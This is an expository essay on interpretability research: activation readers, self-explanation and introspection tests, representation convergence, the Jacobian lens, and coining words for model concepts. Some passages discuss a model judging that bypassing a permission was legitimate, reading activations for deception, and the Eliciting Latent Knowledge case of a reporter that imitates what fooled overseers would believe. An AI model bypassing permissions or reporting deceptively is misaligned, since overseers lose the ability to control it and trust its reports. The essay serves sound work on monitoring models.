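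In one of the mathematics problems, Gemma's wrong answer was the smallest Carmichael number, and the explanation mentioned Carmichael numbers, which are a rare kind of non-prime number. Claude Opus guessed the same mistake without seeing the explanation. Editing the explanation and steering with the difference made Gemma answer correctly, which is some evidence that the explanation identified the cause, though a similar vector from an unrelated problem also worked 17% of the time.

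An activation can represent both a hint and an answer, whether or not the hint produced the answer. Showing a cause requires changing something and observing what happens. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues apply this point to Anthropic's system cards, where a typical claim is that a model regarded bypassing a permission as legitimate. They argue that this claim is reassuring only because it suggests that the model wouldn't have bypassed the permission if it had considered doing so illegitimate, and that activation readers provide limited evidence for that. Researchers also often read activations after the model has acted, and representing a past deception may differ from intending to deceive. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues still consider the tools valuable as evidence of what a model represents, and recommend that system cards separate what the tools revealed from what was visible in the transcript.

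### Whether models explain themselves best

Most activation readers start as copies of the target model. If a model had special access to its own workings, a copy might inherit some of that access, and training models to explain themselves would be a promising alternative to reading their activations from outside.

The usual test trains models A and B on the same data about A's behaviour. If A then predicts its own behaviour better than B does, A may be using something that B lacks. The results conflict. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) reports that a 2024 study by Binder and colleagues found such an advantage. But Karvonen, Ong and colleagues note that the advantage disappeared when the question was whether a hint had changed an answer. In 2026, Belinda Li, Carl Guo and others found an advantage on hints, using Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B.

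Karvonen, Ong and colleagues repeated the test on that pair of models with CHIVE's wider range of behaviours. They trained each model on 23,944 claims about itself and trained the other model on the same claims. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. The researchers suggest that the advantage in self-prediction may be fragile, or that both models need far more data for it to appear when the behaviours are so varied.

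Before training, Qwen3-8B answered "yes" almost every time it was asked whether its verdict on a moral question would change if the user hadn't stated an opinion first. After training on data that contained no tasks designed around hints, it answered "yes" in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of those where it hadn't, compared with 67% and 12% for Opus 4.8. A model can therefore learn to report on itself more accurately, but an outsider with the same data could apparently match it.

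Singh and colleagues found a similar problem in studies of introspection. In one, models received sentences with labels that depended on the models' own activations, and learned to predict the labels of new sentences. Simple classifiers given only the input embeddings, before any layer had processed them, did as well or better, so the models' success need not have required access to their internal states. When Singh and colleagues based the labels on an arbitrary direction unrelated to the sentences' meaning, Llama's accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label.

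Another study asked models to predict, using three categories, how strongly they relied on their own knowledge when a prompt contradicted it. In one version, Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time, while a classifier that saw only two names, such as "France" and the false capital "Rome", was right 50% of the time. These controls remove the evidence for special access but don't prove that models have none. A model that can't report an arbitrary direction might still be able to report a state that matters to its answer.

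A copy of a model reads that model's activations much better than a different model does. In tests by Li and colleagues, a decoder based on Ministral averaged 8% on activations from Llama, compared with 64% for a decoder based on Llama itself. This is probably because a copy already uses the same directions for the same concepts, which is an advantage in reading activations rather than in self-knowledge. Explanations transfer between models better than decoders do. According to Denamganaï, Audrey Anurin found that one model's reconstructor can use explanations written for another model, with a loss equivalent to 20% to 60% of what reinforcement learning had added. Much of the explanations' content must therefore be about the text, which is the same for both models.

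### One transcript, two internal states

A decisive experiment would make it impossible to infer the answer from the transcript. Denamganaï suggests keeping the transcript the same while changing the model's internal states, for example by steering. Li and colleagues suggest using models with different knowledge.

Suppose researchers train two copies of a travel assistant on different timetables, so that the first takes "six" to mean the morning and the second takes it to mean the evening. Both complete Mara's sentence with "four", so the transcripts are identical and can't be used to tell the copies apart. The researchers can confirm the difference by asking each copy, in a separate conversation, which meal Mara should eat before she leaves. They then give each copy's activations at "for" to a reader based on the original assistant, which wasn't trained on either timetable and so can't answer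 from its own weights. If the reader writes "morning" for the first copy and "evening" for the second, it must have got the difference from the activations.

The study would need hundreds of such differences, because one pair of copies would prove little. The differences should come from broad, ordinary training, since a narrow secret could stand out too easily. The researchers would also need a probe for each difference. If the probes detected a difference that the readers missed, the problem would be in the readers, and better training might help. If both missed it, the activation at that token might not contain the difference in any usable form.

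Success would show that activation readers can report what a model assumes, the claim their defenders most need, but not that they can explain why a model acts as it does. Showing that would require an agent with an activation reader to predict the effects of edits better than an agent with only the transcript. The transcript-only agent already scores about 0.81 on CHIVE's test.

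## Whether human language has words for what models represent

English can describe any activation completely by listing its numbers, but a reader would learn nothing from a list of 4,096 decimals. A useful description has to be fairly short and convey what the numbers represent.

Those who expect human language to capture what models represent argue that capable models come to share concepts with each other and with people, since all of them learn about the same world. Sceptics reply that a network's concepts may differ from people's, and that a fluent translation can hide the difference.

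### Agreement between models

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) conjectures that networks trained on different data, and even different media, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. On this account, a photograph and a sentence are both projections of the same underlying events, and larger models, more data and more varied tasks should all bring networks closer to the same representation.

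One way to test this is to give two models the same texts and list each text's nearest neighbours in each model. The score is the share of neighbours that appear on both lists. With 1,000 texts and lists of ten, the score expected by chance for two unrelated models is 10/999, or about 1%.

Other measures compare the two spaces as wholes. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that these measures are easier to inflate. For one popular measure, the chance score grows roughly with $d/n$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $n$ the number of texts, so wide models score as similar even when they have nothing in common. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the deeper models have far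 more chances to get a high score by luck.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems by repeatedly shuffling which vector goes with which text and counting only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. The apparent convergence of whole spaces then largely disappeared. Items still had similar neighbours across models, even between image models and text models, but the similarity in distances to those neighbours disappeared. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a narrower hypothesis, that networks converge on which things are near each other.

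Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting for taking the best match over layers can itself remove the growth in whole-space similarity, so global convergence remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that neighbour and global measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale.

Agreement about neighbours might be enough for explanations in words. Two people can both use the word "breakfast" correctly if they group the same meals together, even if they disagree on how much breakfast differs from dinner. However, these studies compare networks with each other, and networks could agree on a grouping that no person would recognise. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the more basic objection that alignment between models may be spurious correlation unless something fixes what a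 representation is about. It recommends analysing representations through the tasks they serve, which is close to Harding's condition that a model must use them.

### Translating between models

If models share enough structure, a program should be able to translate between their vector spaces without being given pairs of vectors for the same text. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built such a program, vec2vec, for text embeddings that represent a whole passage as a single vector. It learns from a million vectors from each of two models, computed from different texts.

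Small networks convert both kinds of vector into a shared space and back out again. During training, another network tries to tell translated vectors from real ones, and the translators learn to fool it. Training also penalises any change in how the vectors relate to one another, and any error in the round trip,

$$\|F_2(F_1(x))-x\|^2,$$

where $F_1$ translates from model A to model B and $F_2$ translates back. A perfect round trip is possible even with swapped meanings, as in the earlier example of "cat" and "dog", but the other requirements make a swap harder, because the translated vectors must also resemble model B's own.

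Jha and colleagues tested each translation by checking whether its nearest neighbour among 8,192 vectors from the target model was the vector for the same passage. It was for 99% of translations from the model GTR to the model Granite, compared with 0% of untranslated vectors. Across all 20 combinations in the main test, the figure ranged from 82% to 100%. On medical records, which the translators hadn't trained on, it fell to 51% for GTR to Granite and 1% for GTR to another model, E5. The translators may simply have generalised badly, but success on familiar subjects doesn't guarantee success on unusual ones, where concepts without common names seem most likely.

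A verbalizer trained on one language model can also explain features from another, given some paired examples. In an informal 2026 experiment, a researcher fitted a linear map from a layer of Qwen2.5-7B to a layer of Gemma 3 27B, using both models' activations on Wikipedia sentences. The researcher used this map to convert 45 feature directions from a sparse autoencoder for Qwen, then gave them to the verbalizer from Gemma's NLA, which had been trained only on Gemma's activations.

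Its explanations were more similar to those that Qwen's own verbalizer wrote for the same features than to those for other features. The average difference was 0.16 on a text-similarity scale with a maximum of 1, or 0.21 when the researcher blended each direction with an average Gemma activation. But one explanation described a feature labelled as food and recipes as mushroom preparation, and a reader without the original label would have had no reason to doubt it.

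This is evidence that two models from different companies arrange familiar topics in similar ways. The 45 features covered subjects such as war, music and religion, so the experiment didn't test whether a verbalizer can describe a feature that has no familiar name.

### A reporter that imitates people

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center explained how a translation could fail without anyone noticing. They imagine an AI system that operates a vault holding a diamond and predicts what the vault's cameras will show. Another model, the reporter, reads the system's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train the reporter on cases they can judge for themselves.

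Training could produce a direct translator, which puts into words what the system's state represents, or a human simulator, which answers with what it predicts a person watching the footage would conclude.

| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Training: an uneventful day | The diamond is there | The diamond is there |
| Training: the cameras show a thief taking it | The diamond is gone | The diamond is gone |
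| Later: a thief takes it and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera | The diamond is gone | The diamond is there |

Both reporters get a perfect score in training. Adding cases like the last one doesn't help if the people who label them are fooled too, because their labels would then reward the simulator. With better instruments, people could label more cases correctly, but the reporter could learn to simulate a person with those instruments. Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered many remedies, such as favouring simple or fast reporters, and for each one they could imagine a case where it would fail.

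The problem is most serious when the system's concepts differ from ours. If one direction in its state represented "the diamond is in the vault", a direct translator would be easy to learn. But if the system tracked the room through thousands of quantities with no simple relation to diamonds, imitating a person might be easier than translating, in which case training would tend to produce an imitator.

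This thought experiment shows that the failure is possible, not how often it happens. But activation readers learn from similar labels. During its warm start, for example, a verbalizer can match Claude's summaries without translating anything that only the target model represents. The LatentQA decoder behaved somewhat like a human simulator when it guessed the countries of invented people from their names.

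### What a model is ready to say

A method that doesn't learn from human answers avoids this problem. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced one, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens calculates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later in the text.

For each layer $\ell$, they measured how a tiny change in the activation $h_\ell$ at token $t$ changes the final layer at that token and every later one, $t'$. They then averaged the results over a thousand prompts:

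$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t.$$

Multiplying an activation by this table of numbers, rescaling the result, and then multiplying by the unembedding gives every token in the vocabulary a score. An activation might lead to the word "morning" in one prompt for reasons specific to that prompt, so averaging across prompts is needed to keep only its general tendency to produce that word.

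Suppose activations had only two numbers, the unembedding scored "evening" by the first and "morning" by the second, and

$$h_\ell=\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix},\qquad J_\ell=\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad J_\ell h_\ell=\begin{pmatrix}2\\3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The Jacobian lens would rank "morning" above "evening", 3 to 2. The logit lens, which skips $J_\ell$, would rank "evening" first, 3 to 1, because it assumes that directions mean the same thing in every layer.

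The words at the top of the list are often in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" was on the list before the model answered "8". When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered "6". Similar swaps on 50 two-step questions produced the expected new answer 70% of the time.

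These directions cover a small part of the processing. About 25 of them are active at a typical token in the middle layers, and together they never account for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the active set as a few dozen concepts. The number of separate ideas is smaller, since the word "shark" alone also activates the directions for "whale", "fish" and "ocean". When the model read lists of unrelated words, the directions for only about six of those words were active at any moment across all the middle layers combined.

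The small part of a model's representation that is made of word directions has a large influence on what the model can report. Researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it. They computed a vector for each item and split it into a part made of word directions, which accounted for 6% to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping one item's word part for another's put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainders, scaled to the same size.

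To test what else depends on these directions, the researchers erased the ten strongest at every token across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. The model still did almost as well as before at answering multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and finding answers in a passage. Its summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of an unaltered Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Performance on mathematics fell less when the model could write out its steps.

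English can describe at least some of the nine-tenths of a model's representations that lie outside the word directions. Sonnet 4.5 can break lines of text at a consistent width, which requires a running count of characters, yet no number words appear on its list as it does this. When a user asks how long the line is, number words appear and the model answers "46". The researchers describe the count in plain English, including when no number words are on the list. Many of the sparse autoencoder features outside the word directions concern syntax and similar bookkeeping, which English can also describe.

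The lens cannot discover a concept that has no name, because each of its directions belongs to a token in the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues report that some of its token lists make no sense to them. They don't know whether these are noise, concepts without a one-token name, or real content they fail to recognise. Anyone looking for untranslatable states could start with those lists.

A state that a model can report may also reveal little about how it reached its answer. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache note that people often invent explanations of their own mental processes. They suspect a similar gap between explanation and process in language models, because earlier work at Anthropic found that a model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with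 how it added them. The intermediate results of a calculation may therefore be easy to put into words even when the procedure is not.

### Concepts that need several tokens

Some apparent gaps in vocabulary come from the tokenizer. "Black hole" is an ordinary English phrase, but the tokenizer splits it, so the Jacobian lens can show only "black" and "hole" separately, and "black" would also fit "black coffee". Averaging the directions for the two words doesn't solve this, because "black hole" and "hole black" would get the same vector.

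Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, propose a two-stage method called Concept Lens. First, the model receives the original text and a word from the lens, such as "black", and completes the word into candidate phrases. Each candidate then goes into a fixed prompt, with an instruction to remember the concept followed by "The capital of France is Paris". The model's activations on that unrelated sentence, minus their usual values, give a vector for the whole phrase. The program ranks the candidates by how closely their vectors match the activation under study.

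To test the vectors, the researchers split 500 words that are normally single tokens into two pieces each, such as "air" and "port". The resulting vector was closest to the word's original direction at least 98% of the time in all five models, compared with at most 67% for simpler ways of combining the pieces.

The main test used 2,400 sentences that allude to a concept without naming it. For example, to complete a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, a model should represent "black hole" internally before it answers "event horizon". The method placed the right phrase in its top ten for 36.6% of sentences on average, or 54.5% with a variant of the lens that works better in early layers. Template Lens, an earlier method from Anthropic that chooses from a fixed list of phrases, did so for 21.7%. Swapping one concept's vector for another's brought the new answer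 into the model's top ten in 28% to 61% of trials, depending on the model.

Most failures happened because the right phrase was never among the candidates. When the researchers added it by hand, it ranked in the top ten for at least 80% of sentences in every model, so the vector usually contained enough information to identify the phrase once it was proposed. This gives some support to the view that English has enough words for what models represent, but the test included only concepts that already had English names. The model also has access to the original text when it proposes candidates, so a plausible candidate alone is not evidence about the activation. Only the ranking and the exchanges can provide that evidence.

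### Teaching chess concepts to grandmasters

Chess is a better place to look for concepts that people lack, because programs play it much better than any human. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) searched for such concepts in AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself without studying human games.

They looked for directions in AlphaZero's activations that accounted for its plans, using both its network and its search through possible moves. For each concept, they solved

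$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad\text{such that the constraints from AlphaZero's play hold,}$$

which favours a vector $v$ with few non-zero entries. They kept a concept only if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games, and if another AI program that lacked the concept could learn it and make use of it.

The researchers turned the surviving concepts into puzzles without ever translating them into words. Four of the world's top grandmasters solved some of the puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves and then solved more. All four matched AlphaZero's moves more often than before. In one position, most players would capture on h5 with a rook, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to c1 and regroups its pieces on the other side of the board.

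This suggests that people can learn a machine's concept from examples when nobody has a word for it. The evidence is limited because practice alone could explain some of the improvement, and there was no comparison group practising on ordinary puzzles to help rule this out. The grandmasters also had a lifetime of related knowledge, so the same puzzles would probably teach a beginner nothing, which is also a problem with tailored explanations.

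Schut and colleagues report that the concepts often combined known chess ideas in ways that break traditional principles, so they may not have been so foreign. A long English description might therefore have worked as well as the puzzles, but the study didn't compare the two.

### New words for models

People usually fill a gap in their vocabulary by coining a word. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that they should also coin words for concepts that matter in communicating with machines, and outlines a method. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested this method in detail on Gemma 3 4B in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*.

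They added a token to the model's vocabulary and trained only its embedding, leaving every other weight unchanged. The training examples were requests that ended with "Give me a ~ answer", where "~" stands for the new word, followed by answers with some property, such as being a single sentence. The researchers trained a word for each of seven properties on 2,100 examples, then tested it on 100 new questions. The score is the share of the gap between the model's normal answers and the training answers that the word closes:

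$$\frac{\text{score with the word}-\text{normal score}}{\text{score of the training answers}-\text{normal score}}.$$

Gemma's normal answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training answers averaged 1.2. When requests used the new word, answers averaged about two sentences, which closed 98% of the gap.

They also asked Gemma what each new word meant, although it had never been given a definition. A stronger model condensed Gemma's replies into a description, and the researchers replaced the word in the request with this description. They did the same with single-word synonyms from Gemma.

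| Property of the answers | New word | Description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Full of the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven properties | 92% | 83% | 39% |

On average, the descriptions worked nearly as well as the new words, so most of what these embeddings stood for could be put into English. The word for answers full of "like" was an exception. It changed the model's behaviour as intended, but its description recovered only a third of the effect. Gemma's failure to produce an adequate description can't be due to a lack of English words, because "use the word 'like' a lot" would have been adequate.

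A description can also work without being accurate. The description for wrong answers was a request for random words, cut-off sentences and misspellings. It lowered the quality of the answers more than the training examples did, but it would mislead a reader about those examples, which were only incorrect. Andreas and colleagues drew the same distinction between a translation that produces the right behaviour and one that produces the right beliefs.

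When asked for synonyms of a word for single-sentence answers, Gemma suggested "lack". Requesting "a lack answer" then cut Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. Gemma and Gemini share a use of "lack" that English speakers don't, so agreement between models can make it harder to translate their words for people.

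Most of the seven properties already have simple English names. A harder one belongs to answers that a stronger Gemini model assigns a higher probability to than its usual answers. People can define this property but would struggle to recognise it. When asked for such an answer with a new word, Gemma succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 28% when it had five examples in its prompt. The new word therefore conveyed something to the model that is hard to show it by example. People would have to learn what the word means to benefit as well, and the study didn't test whether they could.

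### Evidence that a state cannot be put into words

An activation reader may fail to describe a state even when words for it exist. Oracles missed secret words that a probe could find, Concept Lens missed phrases nobody had proposed, and Gemma couldn't explain its overuse of "like". A convincing case that human language lacks words for a state would have to start from one that the model demonstrably uses, so that changing it changes the model's behaviour in a consistent way.

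Researchers could then give people descriptions of increasing length and ask them to predict, on new texts, whether the state will occur and what it will do. Other people would study labelled examples instead, as the grandmasters did. Suppose people are right 60% of the time with a single word, 75% with a paragraph and 76% with a page, but 95% after studying a hundred examples. The descriptions would be missing something that people can learn, and it might be worth coining a word for it. If people also reached only 76% after studying the examples, while a probe reached 99%, those people could not fully learn the state with that amount of training. Describing the mixture of lateness, formality and word length imagined earlier would probably take a paragraph rather than a single word.

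Even the worst result wouldn't prove that no description exists, because someone might later write a better one. The evidence that none exists would grow stronger as more capable writers tried and failed. The writers could be language models, but the readers should be people, because two models might understand each other perfectly through words like "lack" even if a person couldn't follow the explanation.
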